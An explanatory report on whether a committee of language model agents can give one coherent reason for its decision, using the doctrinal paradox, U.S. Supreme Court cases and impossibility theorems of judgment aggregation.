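# Whether a committee of language model agents can have one coherent reason for its decision

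## What it would mean for a committee of models to have a reason

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' opinions on connected questions into one group opinion. The subject began in legal scholarship with the doctrinal paradox, a puzzle about courts with several judges, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists later took it up. Its usual examples are juries, expert panels and boards, but the members need not be human. Companies and researchers now put one question to several AI systems and combine the answers into a single decision. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) includes combining several AI agents' inputs among the problems that the theory covers.

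Someone affected by such a decision may want to know the reason for it. A single judge can try to give one, but it is less clear what would count as a committee's reason, because the members may have reached the same result through different reasoning, or one of them may have written the explanation after the others had voted. Whether the committee as a whole has a reason depends a good deal on how it combines its members' opinions.

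### Four ways of combining agents

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to respond to text with more text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines an "agent" as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, works through multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, and notes that other authors define the term differently. Members of a committee often do much less. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) surveys systems in which each agent is a language model. Some agents can use a web browser or a programming tool, and the agents generally communicate with one another only through text.

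A committee here means several such agents, or several samples from one model, with a procedure that combines their outputs into one decision. Samples count because a model usually generates text partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Designers can also make the members differ on purpose by assigning each a role or using different model families, such as GPT and Claude.

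The simplest way to combine the models' verdicts is a vote. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, three models each give a verdict on a problem, and the panel adopts the verdict that at least two of them share.

In a debate, the agents read each other's answers and may revise their own, but the committee still needs a way to end the debate with a decision. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), groups of three or seven model judges deliberated and then decided by consensus, by majority or by a vote that gave more weight to confident judges. In *SLMJury*, the debating panels stop as soon as all three agents agree, or take the majority answer after five rounds without agreement.

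A chair reads what the other agents have written and decides alone. Perplexity's Model Council, launched in February 2026, uses this method. According to Thomson Reuters, it sends each query to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and a fourth model writes a single answer from theirs. Microsoft has a feature of the same name that keeps the full reports of the GPT and Claude agents, adds a summary of where they agree and differ, and leaves the choice to the user, so it is not a committee in the sense used here.

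The remaining arrangement is a division of labour, in which each agent settles one question and the rest take its answer as given. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, MetaGPT, where a manager agent sets the requirements for a piece of software and a programmer agent has to meet them. The "AI council" in Duke University's *Using an AI council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026) comes close. Its agents have separate roles, such as citation checker and accessibility reviewer, but they all look at the same question. Real systems mix these arrangements freely, and the council also has a final synthesizer, which does the job of a chair.

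### Propositions, judgment sets and rules

Suppose an online shop lets three agents decide customers' complaints. Everyone accepts the rule that the shop owes a refund if and only if the item arrived damaged and the customer reported the damage within thirty days. A customer complains about a broken vase, and the agents read the file.

| | The vase arrived damaged | The customer reported it in time | The shop owes a refund |
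|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Agent 2 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Agent 3 | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Each column stands for a proposition, a statement that a member can accept or reject. Unlike a preference, a judgment about a proposition can be wrong. Two people who prefer different vases can both be right about what they like, but Agents 2 and 3 cannot both be right about the date of the complaint. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2014) takes this distinction from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

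Under the agreed rule, the damage and the date are premises, and they settle the conclusion, which is whether the shop owes a refund. Whether a statement is a premise or a conclusion depends on the rule being applied. "The shop owes a refund" would be a premise if the next question were whether to send the customer a voucher as well.

An agent's judgment set is everything it accepts on the questions put to it, and rejecting a proposition counts as accepting its negation. Agent 3's set contains "damaged", "not in time" and "no refund". A judgment set is consistent if it contains no contradiction, given the agreed rule. An agent that accepted both premises but denied the refund would have an inconsistent set. A judgment set is complete if it contains an answer to every question. An agent that accepted "damaged" and took no side on the other questions would have a consistent but incomplete set.

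A set is deductively closed if it contains every answer to the questions asked that follows from its contents. An agent that accepts both premises but takes no position on the refund has a set that is consistent but not closed. A set that is both consistent and complete is always closed. If it lacked some consequence of its contents, it would have to contain the negation of that consequence, because it is complete, and it would then be inconsistent. Grossi and Pigozzi point out that the reverse does not hold. The agent that accepts only the damage has a closed set, since nothing about the date or the refund follows from damage alone, but the set is incomplete.

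An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the members' judgment sets into one for the committee. In symbols it is a function F, with J = F(J₁, J₂, J₃), where J₁ to J₃ are the sets of the three agents and J is the committee's. The standard theory assumes that the sets going in are consistent and complete. It does not build the same assumption about J into the definition, and the choice of rule makes a difference even for one broken vase:

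- If the committee accepts whatever a majority accepts, it accepts the damage, the date and the refund.
- If it accepts only what all three accept, it accepts the damage and has no view on anything else, so its judgment set is incomplete.
- If a single vote is enough, it accepts that the customer reported in time and also that the customer did not, which is a contradiction.

The definition does not require a ballot. Dietrich and List apply it to animals that settle on a direction of travel by moving off, and a committee chair can fit it too. However, a language model acting as chair is strictly a lottery over outcomes, rather than a single function, if it gives different answers on two readings of the same file. Debate also changes the members' judgment sets before any rule combines them, which is why Grossi and Pigozzi treat deliberation separately, as a transformation of judgments.

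### What caused a decision and what justifies it

There are at least two correct answers to why the committee refunded the customer. One is that two of the three agents voted for the refund, which explains how the decision came about. Another is that the vase arrived broken and the customer complained in time, and these facts count in favour of the refund.

Philosophers have worked on this difference mostly for individual people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which someone acts, and both from facts that merely explain the action. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour and may also be the minister's own reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help a husband's low-sugar drinks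 company. Reducing obesity would still be a reason for the tax, but it would not be the minister's reason. In the opposite kind of case, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but the consideration he acted on is false, because she has not been unfaithful.

*Stage setting* (Logins, 2022) describes a candidate who missed out on a job because the hiring committee was biased. The bias explains the rejection but does not justify it. Kaesberg reports a voting experiment in which language models were sensitive to the order of the possible answers. If a panel picks an option because it was listed first, its position is the reason in the causal sense, but nobody would offer it as a justification.

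With a person, the two senses of a reason, cause and justification, often overlap, because people act on considerations that they take to be good ones. It is much less obvious that a committee acts on considerations at all. Whether some groups do is a question about group agents, which are groups with beliefs and goals of their own. For most committees of models, it is safer to begin by asking whether a proposed reason caused the decision and whether it justifies it.

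### Three tests of a rationale

A rationale is a set of premises offered as the reason for a decision. A committee can decide without one. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) prompts a "representative agent", a kind of chair, to provide "one consistent and justified conclusion", but the accompanying question prompts call for the answer alone and include the instruction "Do not explain the reason."

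In the cases that follow, this report applies three tests to any rationale that a committee offers or that someone offers on its behalf. The tests are a working tool rather than an established standard. They are also modest, since none of them requires the premises to be true. A committee that is as mistaken about the vase as Othello was about Desdemona can pass all three.

In the best case, the shop's committee votes on each premise by majority, both premises pass, and it pays. The shop writes to the customer that the vase arrived damaged and that the complaint came in time. This rationale is consistent, supported and operative.

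To be consistent, a rationale must entail the decision, given the agreed rule, without contradicting itself. Contradictions are ruled out because in ordinary logic anything follows from them. Premises that included both "in time" and "not in time" would justify refusing the refund as well as paying it. Most rationales that fail this test, however, do so because they don't entail the decision. Suppose the shop writes only, "We are refunding you because the vase arrived damaged." All three agents accept that premise, and if they had rejected it there would have been no refund. But damage alone does not entail a refund under the shop's rule. Another customer whose vase also arrived damaged, but who complained after three months, could fairly ask why the same reason did not apply to them. Adding the premise that the complaint was made in time fixes this.

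A rationale is supported if the committee accepts its premises under the committee's own rule. Acceptance by some or even most members is not enough if the rule requires more. In a variant of the shop example, all three agents must agree before the committee accepts or rejects a premise. The shop also gives customers the benefit of the doubt on dates, so it pays for a damaged item unless the committee rejects the claim that the complaint came in time. Agent 3 still thinks the complaint was late, so the committee has no view on the date and the refund goes out. If the shop sends the same letter as before, the letter's premises entail the refund, and the shop would have refused to pay if all three agents had found the complaint late. But the committee never accepted the premise that the complaint was in time. It could truthfully have written that its members had not agreed that the complaint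 was late.

The last test is whether the rationale is operative, meaning that the decision would have changed had the committee rejected the premises. We can apply it by changing the members' judgments until the committee rejects the premises, letting each member redraw its own conclusion, and running the same procedure again. Suppose the shop has gone back to majority voting, but a programmer has set the system to pay every claim under ten euros regardless of the votes, and the vase cost eight. The committee accepts both premises, and they entail the refund, but the rationale is not operative because the customer would have got the money anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example involving one person, who has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning (there will be no time later, and it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour) but may act on only one of them.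 The philosopher Donald Davidson used such cases to argue that the reasons people act on are causes.

The operative test covers all the premises together, because a decision can have more than one sufficient ground. If the shop also refunded wrong deliveries, and the vase was both broken and the wrong colour, rejecting either premise alone would change nothing, although together they account for the refund. A premise that had no effect on the decision can therefore pass as part of the group, so anyone who suspects this can repeat the test one premise at a time.

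An outsider will find this test the hardest to apply by reading the explanation, however well written, because it requires rerunning the committee with one belief altered and everything else the same. That is impossible with a human court, but something close to it is possible with language models, provided one runs the comparison often enough to tell a real change from the models' ordinary variation.

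## Three judges and a broken contract: when the votes on the reasons contradict the verdict

In the case of the broken vase, the majority views on the damage, the date and the refund were consistent with each other, but majority views can also be inconsistent. The standard example comes from Kornhauser and Sager, the two legal scholars who distinguished judgments from preferences. In *The Many as One*, they imagine a plaintiff who sues for breach of contract before three judges. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

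| | There was a valid contract | The defendant broke it | The defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Judge 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Judge 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts, 2–1 | accepts, 2–1 | rejects, 2–1 |

In *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, Friedman and Weymark (2021) assume that the parties had some agreement, and ask whether it was legally binding and whether the defendant broke it. This avoids the problem that nobody can break a contract that does not exist. Judge 3 thinks that the defendant broke the agreement but that it was not legally binding. Each judge's judgment set is consistent, but the three views in the bottom row contradict each other.

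The court can reach a verdict in two ways. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes on each premise and then deduces the conclusion. Two of the three judges find that there was a contract, and two find that there was a breach, so the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge draws a conclusion privately, and the court counts only the conclusions. Two of the three judges then find for the defendant, who is not liable. The votes on the premises and the votes on the conclusion give opposite verdicts, which Kornhauser and Sager named the doctrinal paradox.

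It happens because the two majorities overlap too little. Judges 1 and 2 make up the majority for the contract, Judges 1 and 3 the majority for the breach, and only Judge 1 belongs to both. On a panel of any size, let *a* be the number of judges who accept both premises, *b* the number who accept only the contract, *c* the number who accept only the breach, and *d* the number who accept neither. The paradox arises whenever

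- *a + b > c + d* (a majority accepts the contract),
- *a + c > b + d* (a majority accepts the breach), and
- *a < b + c + d* (a majority rejects liability).

The majorities for the premises can be large. On a panel of 100 judges, 75 could accept that there was a contract and 74 that it was breached, while only 49 accepted both.

Philosophers call the general form of the problem the discursive dilemma. The majority's judgments here are "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable". Any two of these are compatible, but all three together contradict the legal rule. Friedman and Weymark credit this observation to Christian List and Philip Pettit, and trace the formal theory of judgment aggregation to it. They also point out that the paradox depends on the exact legal rule. If a contract and a breach were sufficient but not necessary for liability, Judge 2 or Judge 3 could find the defendant liable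 on some other ground, and the paradox would disappear. Changing the voting rule is a less promising solution, because a family of impossibility theorems shows that the problem also arises under other voting rules.

### Which verdict has a rationale

Suppose the court uses the premise-based procedure and orders the defendant to pay. Its rationale is that there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. These premises entail liability, a majority accepts each of them, and if the court had rejected them, the defendant would have paid nothing. The rationale is therefore consistent, supported and operative. But the defendant has to pay even though two of the three judges think the defendant owes nothing.

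Under the conclusion-based procedure, the defendant wins, but the court then struggles to tell the plaintiff why. It could say that there was no valid contract. That would entail the verdict, but only Judge 3 believes it, so the rationale is not supported. It is not operative either, because the defendant wins even though the court rejects it by two votes to one. Saying that there was no breach fails in the same way. Giving both reasons together is worse, because no judge accepts both.

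The court would still lack a rationale if it said that either there was no valid contract or there was no breach. This statement passes the three tests if they are applied mechanically: Judges 2 and 3 both accept it, it entails the verdict, and if the court had rejected it the plaintiff would have won. But under the legal rule it is equivalent to saying that the defendant is not liable, so the plaintiff learns nothing from it beyond the verdict. If the plaintiff asks which was missing, the contract or the breach, the court cannot answer, because one majority found a valid contract and another found a breach. A rationale has to use the agreed premises themselves, and the majority findings on those contradict the verdict.

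The judges could still honestly report that one of them found no contract and another found no breach. That would explain how the verdict came about, but it would give the reasons of two judges rather than the court's.

### One justice changes the result: Arizona v. Fulminante

The U.S. Supreme Court normally uses the conclusion-based procedure. Its nine justices vote on the outcome, then write or join opinions that explain their votes. But a justice who has lost on one question can choose to accept the majority's answer and reason from it. In 1991, whether a death sentence stood depended on such a choice.

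An Arizona jury had convicted Oreste Fulminante of murdering his eleven-year-old stepdaughter. Part of the evidence was a confession he had made in prison to Anthony Sarivola, an inmate who was secretly a paid FBI informant. Sarivola had offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth about the killing. Arizona's highest court ruled that the confession was coerced and ordered a new trial without it, and the state appealed.

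The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) depended on three questions. The first was whether the confession was coerced. If it wasn't, the conviction would stand. The second was whether the harmless-error rule applied to coerced confessions. Under this rule, a court can uphold a conviction despite a mistake at the trial if it is clear beyond a reasonable doubt that the mistake did not contribute to the verdict. If the rule did not apply, Fulminante would automatically get a new trial. If it did, the third question was whether using this confession had been harmless, given that he had also confessed to Sarivola's future wife.

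| | Coerced? | Does the rule apply? | Harmless? | Result on own views | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | new trial | new trial |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | conviction stands | conviction stands |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | conviction stands | new trial |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | conviction stands | conviction stands |
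| Souter | no | yes | took no side | conviction stands | conviction stands |
| Court | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 5–3 | conviction stands, 5–4 | new trial, 5–4 |

The last two columns differ only in Kennedy's row. Kennedy thought the confession was not coerced, and on that view the conviction should have stood. But five colleagues disagreed, and he wrote that he would accept their holding to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a capital case. He then agreed with White's group that the error was not harmless, which made five votes for a new trial. If he had followed his own view of the confession, five justices would have voted to let the conviction stand.

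White's group also deferred. Its four members lost on the second question and then applied the harmless-error rule they had just argued against. Their deference did not change the result, since they favoured a new trial either way.

The Court could therefore give Fulminante and the state of Arizona a rationale: the confession was coerced, the harmless-error rule applied, and the error was not harmless. These premises entail a new trial, and each had a majority. The rationale also affected the outcome. If one of the five justices who found coercion had changed sides, Kennedy would have had no majority to defer to, and the conviction would have stood. But the second premise made no difference in Fulminante's own case, however much it mattered to later defendants, because he would also have received a new trial if the Court had held that the harmless-error rule did not apply.

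More surprisingly, none of the nine justices believed the whole rationale. White's group rejected the second premise, Scalia rejected the third, and the other four rejected the first. In the contract case, at least Judge 1 could have sincerely written the court's opinion. A premise-based procedure can therefore produce a good argument that no member of the group accepts.

It also needs members to answer questions they consider irrelevant. Kennedy and Souter both thought the confession voluntary, so in their view the question of harm did not need to be answered. Kennedy answered it anyway and Souter did not, so the last count adds up to eight.

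### When the disputed premise is the rule itself

Many real examples, like the contract case, have two openly separate questions. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a former coal company challenged a federal law under two clauses of the Constitution. Four justices thought the law violated only the first clause, one thought it violated only the second, and four thought it violated neither. By Cohen's count in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, the company lost 5–4 on the first argument and 8–1 on the second, but won the case 5–4.

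Cohen studies a version of the paradox that can arise even when a case appears to raise only one question. Courts usually follow precedents, which are earlier rulings on similar matters. When the only dispute seems to be whether a precedent covers the new case, any judge can raise a second question by asking whether the precedent was right.

In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), taxpayers wanted to challenge executive branch spending that they said promoted religion. An older case, *Flast v. Cohen*, had allowed taxpayers to challenge such spending when the legislature authorised it. Four justices thought *Flast* was good law and covered the new case. Three thought it was good law but didn't cover spending by the executive. The remaining two, Scalia and Thomas, thought it logically covered the new case but was wrong and should be overruled. So the justices favoured keeping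 *Flast* by 7–2 and thought it covered the case by 6–3, but they ruled against the taxpayers by 5–4.

Cohen found eleven cases of this kind, the earliest from 1949. Nine were constitutional cases, in which justices feel freer to reject precedents. Other scholars had identified about twenty voting paradoxes in the Court's whole history and regarded them as rare, because they assumed a case needed two separate issues to produce one. According to Cohen, almost any case that rests on a precedent could do so.

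Friedman and Weymark reply that this paradox is not logically new. The two premises are "the precedent is good law" and "it covers this case", and the table has the same pattern as in the contract case. That seems right, but one or two members can set off Cohen's variety more easily, which matters in practice. The parties had directly asked the Court to overrule the precedent in only four of the eleven cases, and in *Hein* neither side had. If Scalia and Thomas had treated *Flast* as settled and followed it where they said it led, the taxpayers would have won. Cohen suspects that justices sometimes raise such questions to get the result they want, but concedes that nothing in the *Hein* opinion proves it. The shop's committee would face the same difficulty if one agent found that the thirty-day limit covered a complaint but was unfair, and that the committee should ignore it.

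Eleven is probably an undercount. Cohen searched only for cases without a majority opinion in which some justice discussed overruling a precedent, and could recognise a paradox only where the justices had written down enough of their views. Friedman and Weymark propose a twelfth case, *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland* (2012), but it depends on Scalia's view of a question his opinion did not answer. They reconstruct that view from his other writings and claim only that the case is "arguably" an instance. The designer of a committee of models can at least require every member to answer every question.

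### Voting on how to vote

Legal scholars disagree about what a court should do when it foresees the paradox. According to Friedman and Weymark, John Rogers and Maxwell Stearns favour the conclusion-based procedure, while David Post and Steven Salop favour the premise-based one. Supporters of voting on the premises argue that it is fairer to the parties and gives lower courts and the public clearer guidance, since the reasons then lead to the result. The main objection is that somebody has to decide what the premises are. A judge who can split one issue into two, or add a new one, can change the verdict without changing anyone's mind. Cohen adds that precedents rest on earlier precedents, so a court that voted separately on each of them could reopen a whole area of law.

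In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) reject both general rules and propose a "metavote". When the paradox arises, the judges should discuss which procedure suits the case and then vote on which to use. They should consider factors such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. A court might prefer to vote on the premises when hundreds of lower courts are waiting for guidance, and on the conclusion when the case is unlikely to recur and the outcome matters greatly to the person involved.

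The proposal makes the choice deliberate, but the judges already know which result each procedure gives. In the contract case, Judges 2 and 3 want the defendant to win, which is the result of the conclusion-based procedure. If each judge votes for the procedure that produces their preferred verdict, the metavote is just a second vote on the verdict, and the conclusion-based procedure wins by two votes to one. The same will happen in every case of the paradox, because the people who favour the majority's conclusion are by definition a majority. The metavote can lead to the premise-based result only if at least one member of that majority puts the procedure ahead of the outcome, as Kennedy did.

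Choosing a procedure could also lead to a regress. The judges need reasons for their choice, and they may disagree about those reasons in the same pattern as they did about the contract. They would then have to decide whether to vote on each reason or only on the final choice.

Nash also criticises the metavote in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts* and, according to Friedman and Weymark, proposes an alternative that still varies with the context. Friedman and Weymark quote the economist Philippe Mongin, who says that participants in the whole debate conflate several separate issues and that "much remains to be done".

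The first objection is easier to meet for a committee of models, because the designer can fix the procedure before any case arrives, when nobody knows whom it will favour. This gives up the flexibility that Kornhauser and Sager wanted, since the designer has to choose without seeing the case. It then matters which procedure is more often correct, and that depends on how reliable the members are.

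### From courts to any group that gives reasons

Kornhauser and Sager note that the pattern in the contract table can appear in any group of three or more whose decision breaks down into at least two smaller ones. As they present his view, the philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and holds that many kinds of group should answer as a whole for their decisions, as a single person does, and should follow their reasons when the reasons and the outcome conflict. He argues that a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has committed itself democratically to principles that require the decision, and only if the members had a proper chance to contest those principles. If people debated and accepted the premises, the premises should settle the matter.

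Kornhauser and Sager think this goes too far, and they begin with three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care about the food, while Jane cares about the distance. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, but Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant does. If the friends vote on what matters, food wins, and if they vote on whose food is better, the rib restaurant wins. But two of the three, Patricia and Jane, want to go to the bistro, so they should go there. The friends are combining preferences rather than judgments, so nobody needs to approve their reasons.

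Kornhauser and Sager give a harder example, which is about values. A third of a community wants to keep a restrictive abortion law, a third wants to relax it for the sake of gender equality, and a third wants to relax it for the sake of personal autonomy. Only a third of the community supports each reason for relaxing the law, so a vote on the reasons would keep it in place, even though two thirds think it unjust. Kornhauser and Sager argue that people are often more sure that a law is unjust than of the principle they would cite to explain why, and that the shared conclusion can then be the community's reason.

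This is a good objection to a rule for all groups, but it is weaker where the members have agreed on the premises beforehand. Kornhauser and Sager themselves say that legal doctrine fixes what counts as a reason in court, and that judges could follow a premise-based rule, even if they would be unwise to do so every time. A committee of models that applies a written refund policy is in much the same position as the court. If someone asks it for the best plan for a city park without giving criteria, it is closer to the friends or the community, and somebody would have to decide what the reasons are before the committee could vote on them.

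Pettit's demand also applies across decisions. Suppose a legislature passes one law that is justified only if some claim A is true, and later passes another that is justified only if A is false. Even if it voted carefully on its reasons each time, it cannot defend both laws to someone who objects. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that anyone who wants a group to act on its reasons in one decision must also want those reasons to be consistent over time. They count this against Pettit, since real legislatures are rarely that consistent.

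A court can achieve consistency more easily than coherence. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, observe that if each judge acts consistently from case to case, so will the court, but that coherence also depends on whether the judges share an understanding of what makes the law coherent. A committee that only counts conclusions could therefore give the same answer to the same complaint every time and still have no body of principles behind its answers. A reply to the two scholars, *On the many as one*, accepts that nobody expects people in a market to act with one mind, but asks whether we should expect it of legislatures and courts.

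## An expert panel on the economy: why no voting rule removes the problem

The court in the contract case contradicted itself because it took a majority vote on every question. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that any voting rule that meets three fair-sounding conditions can produce such contradictions. Their theorem parallels an earlier one about preferences. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found that a majority can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, observes that the doctrinal paradox is related to the new theorem as Condorcet's paradox is to Arrow's.

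### A proof with three members

The theorem covers any group of two or more members who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation, "not-(P and Q)". In the shop's committee, P could be that the vase arrived damaged and Q that the customer reported it in time. Every member's judgment set is consistent, complete and deductively closed, and the committee's set has to be as well. The rule that produces it must meet three conditions:

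- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of judgment sets that the members could hold.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap their judgment sets, so nobody's judgments carry special weight.
- Systematicity: the committee's view on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

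Given anonymity and systematicity, the committee's judgment on a proposition depends only on how many members support it. If two propositions have the same number of supporters, the committee must accept both or reject both. Suppose three members judge as follows.

| | P | Q | P and Q | not-(P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Member 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
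| Member 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

P, Q and not-(P and Q) have two supporters each, so the committee must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it must also accept "P and Q" by deductive closure, which contradicts its acceptance of not-(P and Q). If it rejects them, it must accept "P and Q" by completeness, because it has rejected the negation. Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which it has rejected. The committee contradicts itself in both cases, so no rule meets all the conditions.

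The same argument extends to any larger odd number of members by adding them in pairs. In each pair, one member accepts both P and Q and the other accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to P, to Q and to not-(P and Q), so the three still have equal support. When the number of members is even, and half accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation, the committee must accept both of these propositions or neither.

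The proof does not assume majority voting. A perverse rule that accepted whatever only a minority supported would also produce a contradiction, because it would conclude that the vase was not damaged, that the complaint was not in time, and that the vase was damaged and the complaint was in time. A rule requiring unanimity would avoid contradiction here, but only because it would reach no conclusion on any of the questions.

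The theorem rules out a guarantee that the committee will be consistent, but the committee can still avoid contradicting itself in particular cases. If all three agents agree, for example, any sensible rule works. List and Pettit also point out that real people seldom have judgment sets as tidy as the theorem assumes. This makes the result stronger, because even flawless members can produce a committee that contradicts itself.

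### Counting the conclusion differently

Systematicity is the easiest of the three conditions to doubt. The economist Philippe Mongin comments in a 2018 survey chapter, *Judgment Aggregation*, that it has little in its favour except that many voting rules satisfy it. Perhaps a conclusion should need fewer votes than a premise. Suppose the court keeps majority voting on the contract and the breach, but finds the defendant liable as soon as one judge does. In the original case, this gives a consistent result, since the court finds a contract, a breach and liability. But if Judge 1 still accepted both premises and the other two judges rejected both, the court would find no contract and no breach, yet hold the defendant liable because of Judge 1's vote.

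Later theorems show that adjustments of this kind often fail. They assume only independence, which is weaker than systematicity. Under independence, the committee's view on a question depends only on the members' views on that question, but different questions may have different thresholds. The theorems also require the committee to accept whatever all its members accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, if the questions are sufficiently interconnected, the only rules that always produce a consistent and complete set of judgments under these conditions are dictatorships, in which the committee adopts one fixed member's judgments. The version of Arrow's theorem for people who are never indifferent between two options follows as a special case.

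The encyclopedia lists the court's questions among the sufficiently connected ones, but Mongin gives a more exact condition. The court's questions meet it if the judges also vote on the legal rule that links the premises to liability. If they take that rule for granted, as they did in the contract case, the court can still always avoid contradiction by requiring unanimity. It would find a valid contract, a breach or liability only if all three judges did, and would otherwise find the opposite. This works because all the judges accept liability exactly when all of them accept both premises. In the contract case, the court would find no contract, no breach and no liability.

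The drawback is that one judge's doubt about a claim overrides two judges' belief in it, but never the reverse. The court would tell the plaintiff that there was no valid contract and no breach, although two of the three judges disagreed with each finding. This rule might suit a committee that decides whether a product is safe to release, where one member's objection should perhaps be enough to block it. It is a poor rule for the shop, unless the shop wants to refuse most refunds.

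### Productivity, employment and GDP

Language models can give scores and estimates instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and a committee that averages these numbers seems less likely to fall into a stark contradiction. Combining numbers can work very well when there is only one question. Dietrich and List recall an experiment that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which about 800 visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

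The difficulty returns when several numbers depend on each other. In Dietrich and List's main example, three experts estimate a country's productivity (GDP per worker), employment (the number of workers) and GDP in a future year. All three accept that GDP equals productivity times employment.

| | Productivity (euros) | Employment (workers) | GDP (euros) | Product of the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
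| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion | 2,756 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion | 3,090 billion |

Each expert's figures fit the equation, but neither the medians nor the averages do. The medians miss by 144 billion euros and the averages by about 74 billion. The median fails because Expert 3 is in the middle on productivity and employment but has the lowest estimate of GDP, so the panel takes its GDP figure from somebody else. The average fails because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. For productivity x and employment y,

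average(x × y) = average(x) × average(y) + covariance(x, y),

where the covariance measures how far the two estimates rise and fall together across the experts. Here it is about −74 billion, because Expert 2 combines the lowest productivity with the highest employment. The averages would fit the equation only if the covariance happened to be zero.

If the panel published the median GDP of 2,900 billion and gave its median productivity and employment as the reason, the rationale would be inconsistent, because multiplying those two medians gives a different number. A reader could easily check this, but the mistake would be harder to spot in a report from a committee of models that multiplied a dozen scores together.

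### Six conditions that no rule can meet

Dietrich and List prove that the trouble is not special to medians and averages. Their Theorem 1 concerns six conditions on an aggregation rule:

- Universality: the rule accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments.
- Collective rationality: the committee's judgments are always complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: the rule treats all members equally.
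- Pairwise neutrality: if the committee splits into two camps, each backing one full set of answers, the camp that wins would also win if the camps exchanged their answers.
- Issuewise independence: the committee's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if a member switches to the committee's own answers, those answers stay the same.

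No rule satisfies all six when the problem is "non-simple". A problem is non-simple if it contains three or more answers that cannot all be true together but become consistent when any one of them is dropped. The panel's medians for productivity (106 thousand), employment (26 million) and GDP (2,900 billion) are an example, because any two of them can be right but not all three. The refund and contract cases are also non-simple, as is almost any decision that depends on two or more premises.

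On yes-or-no questions, it takes at least three majority decisions to produce an inconsistency, because any two majorities on the same committee share at least one member. If each majority accepts a proposition, the shared member accepts both, and since that member is consistent, the two propositions are compatible. Three majorities need not have any member in common, and in the contract case nobody accepts all three of the court's findings.

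The theorem would be false without reinforcement monotonicity. Suppose a company's agents estimate domestic sales, exports and total sales. Because the total is a sum rather than a product, the average total always equals average domestic sales plus average exports, so averaging would satisfy the other five conditions. But it violates reinforcement monotonicity. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, and it rises when a member switches from 10 to the group's estimate of 15. Dietrich and List wonder whether this is a good enough reason to rule out averaging. They answer that reinforcement monotonicity, like independence, protects against manipulation.

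### Members who want to win

A member can manipulate the committee's answer to a question if a dishonest report would move that answer closer to the member's own. Expert 2 believes that employment will be 39 million, but the panel's average is 30 million. By reporting 66 million, Expert 2 could raise the average to exactly 39 million. The same lie would leave the median at 26 million.

According to Dietrich and List's Theorem 2, any rule that accepts all consistent inputs and cannot be manipulated must satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. If a rule violates independence, some member can sometimes change the answer to one question by lying about another, and if it violates reinforcement monotonicity, some member can gain by lying about the question itself. Theorem 3 follows from Theorems 1 and 2. If a non-manipulable rule also satisfied universality, collective rationality,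 anonymity and pairwise neutrality, it would meet all six conditions of Theorem 1, which is impossible for a non-simple problem.

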